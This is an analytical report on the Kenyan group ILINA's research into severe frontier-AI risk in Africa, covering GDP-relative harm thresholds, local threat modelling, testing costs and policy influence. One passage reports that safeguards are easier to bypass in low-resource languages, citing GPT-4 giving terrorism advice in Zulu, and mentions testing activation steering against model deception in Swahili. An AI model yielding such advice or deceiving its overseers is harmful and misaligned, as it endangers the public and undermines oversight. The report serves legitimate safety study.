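ILINA also asks when an unlikely catastrophe counts as a "material" risk. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 deaths looks negligible if a court considers only the probability. But multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives 100 expected deaths, which a court would be unlikely to call trivial. California's law on frontier AI defines catastrophic risk partly as a "foreseeable and material" risk, so the answer could decide cases under that law.

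Threat modelling starts with how a harm would come about, which Ireri and colleagues divide into a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (the weakness that lets it do damage) and exposure (where the two meet). Their example is the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955. The hazard was much the same everywhere, but tropical Africa had weaker health systems and far more people at risk, and a strategy that succeeded elsewhere failed there. Similarly, an AI system that writes convincing incitement is more dangerous in a country with armed factions and few fact-checkers, and radio or text messages can carry that incitement to people who are offline.

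### Testing AI for African conditions

The same paper, published in February 2026, is ILINA's most developed finished research on severe risk. Four of its nine authors hold posts at both ILINA and a research hub at the University of Cape Town. The paper is a conceptual study based on existing literature and includes no tests of AI systems.

They count a risk as severe if frontier AI could suddenly kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost a country 5 per cent of its annual GDP. They include only harm that would not have happened without the AI. They consider OpenAI's and Anthropic's economic thresholds of hundreds of billions of dollars far too high for Africa. The table applies their GDP figures to both approaches.

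| Country | GDP | 5 per cent of GDP | A $200 billion loss compared with GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 5.6 per cent |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 154 per cent |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | 243 times GDP |

The proposal would hardly change the threshold for Britain, but it would cut Kenya's to a small fraction of what the companies use. It is a good criticism of the companies' frameworks but a weaker one of the California and New York laws, which both use a threshold of $1 billion, already less than 5 per cent of Kenya's GDP. The new rule would be stricter than those laws only for very small economies.

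Ireri and colleagues then suggest ways to forecast harm that suit local conditions. Where few people know both AI and the country, they propose asking AI specialists what a model can do and local health or conflict experts what would follow if someone used it there. Where the state is weak, they recommend working out who is supposed to step in when a system goes wrong, and what happens if the power or the internet is down at that moment.

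ILINA researchers also asked whether AI could become misaligned, or pursue aims its developers didn't intend, in a distinctively African way, and concluded that it could not. Developers everywhere train models with the same mathematics and similar designs, and African data is part of the wider range of human behaviour. The conclusion is more credible because ILINA might have found it convenient to claim a special African danger. Unfamiliar languages and conditions can still expose flaws that tests elsewhere missed, which supports running existing tests in African settings rather than building a separate African theory of misalignment.

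Wiaterek and colleagues note that users can more easily get round a model's safeguards in languages with little training data, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on terrorism when someone asked in Zulu. In May 2026, Ashioya Jotham, one of ILINA's technical fellows, was testing whether a method for discouraging deception in models also works in Swahili. The method, activation steering, alters a model's internal signals as it runs. If it fails in Swahili, a developer who checked it only in English would have a false sense of security. No results appear to be public yet.

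Such experiments are hard to run from Nairobi. According to the Brookings essay, only 1 per cent of surveyed data scientists on the African platform Zindi had specialised AI chips on site, and another 4 per cent paid to use them over the internet. One widely used chip cost 75 per cent of Kenya's GDP per person. The essay also cites Sienka Dounia, an ILINA researcher and former fellow, who said developers were sceptical when he asked for access to their models.

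Ireri and colleagues estimate that testing a leading commercial model costs up to $6,000 a month for 50 million tokens, the chunks of text that companies charge for. That seems too high. At the minimum price they quote, $10 per million tokens, the monthly bill would be $500, and $6,000 would cover a year. They suggest using cheap models for routine work and saving expensive ones for the hardest cases.

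### Whether governments have used the work

The paper mainly recommends that African policymakers write safety testing into their AI laws and strategies and fund local testing, including African safety research institutions. ILINA could benefit from such funding. No law, public consultation or official body appears to have drawn on this paper or ILINA's earlier ones.

There is some evidence of contact with people who make or shape policy. Grace Chege, a Junior Research Scholar at ILINA, spoke on the panel of Brookings' public webinar *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025). Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* reports that Michelle Malonza, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, co-moderated a discussion that included an ambassador. Events like these can introduce researchers to officials, but they aren't evidence that anyone changed a policy afterwards.

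The Cape Town hub may offer ILINA a better route to influencing policy. At the event described in AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*, a senior British official hoped the hub would become a "centre of gravity" for African-led research. In *Policy & Governance Work*, the University of Cape Town promises quick research for African governments and support for their delegations abroad. Through their posts at the hub, ILINA's researchers could reach ministries that would never come across a paper from a small organisation in Nairobi. Outsiders would then struggle to distinguish ILINA's influence from the hub's.

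The lack of citations is weak evidence that ILINA has had no influence, since officials often take advice without recording its source, and the 2026 paper is less than a year old. Kenya's AI policy could be a clearer test. If it required developers to test their systems under Kenyan conditions, or defined serious harm relative to the size of the economy, it would match ILINA's proposals closely enough to ask whether the drafters had read them.
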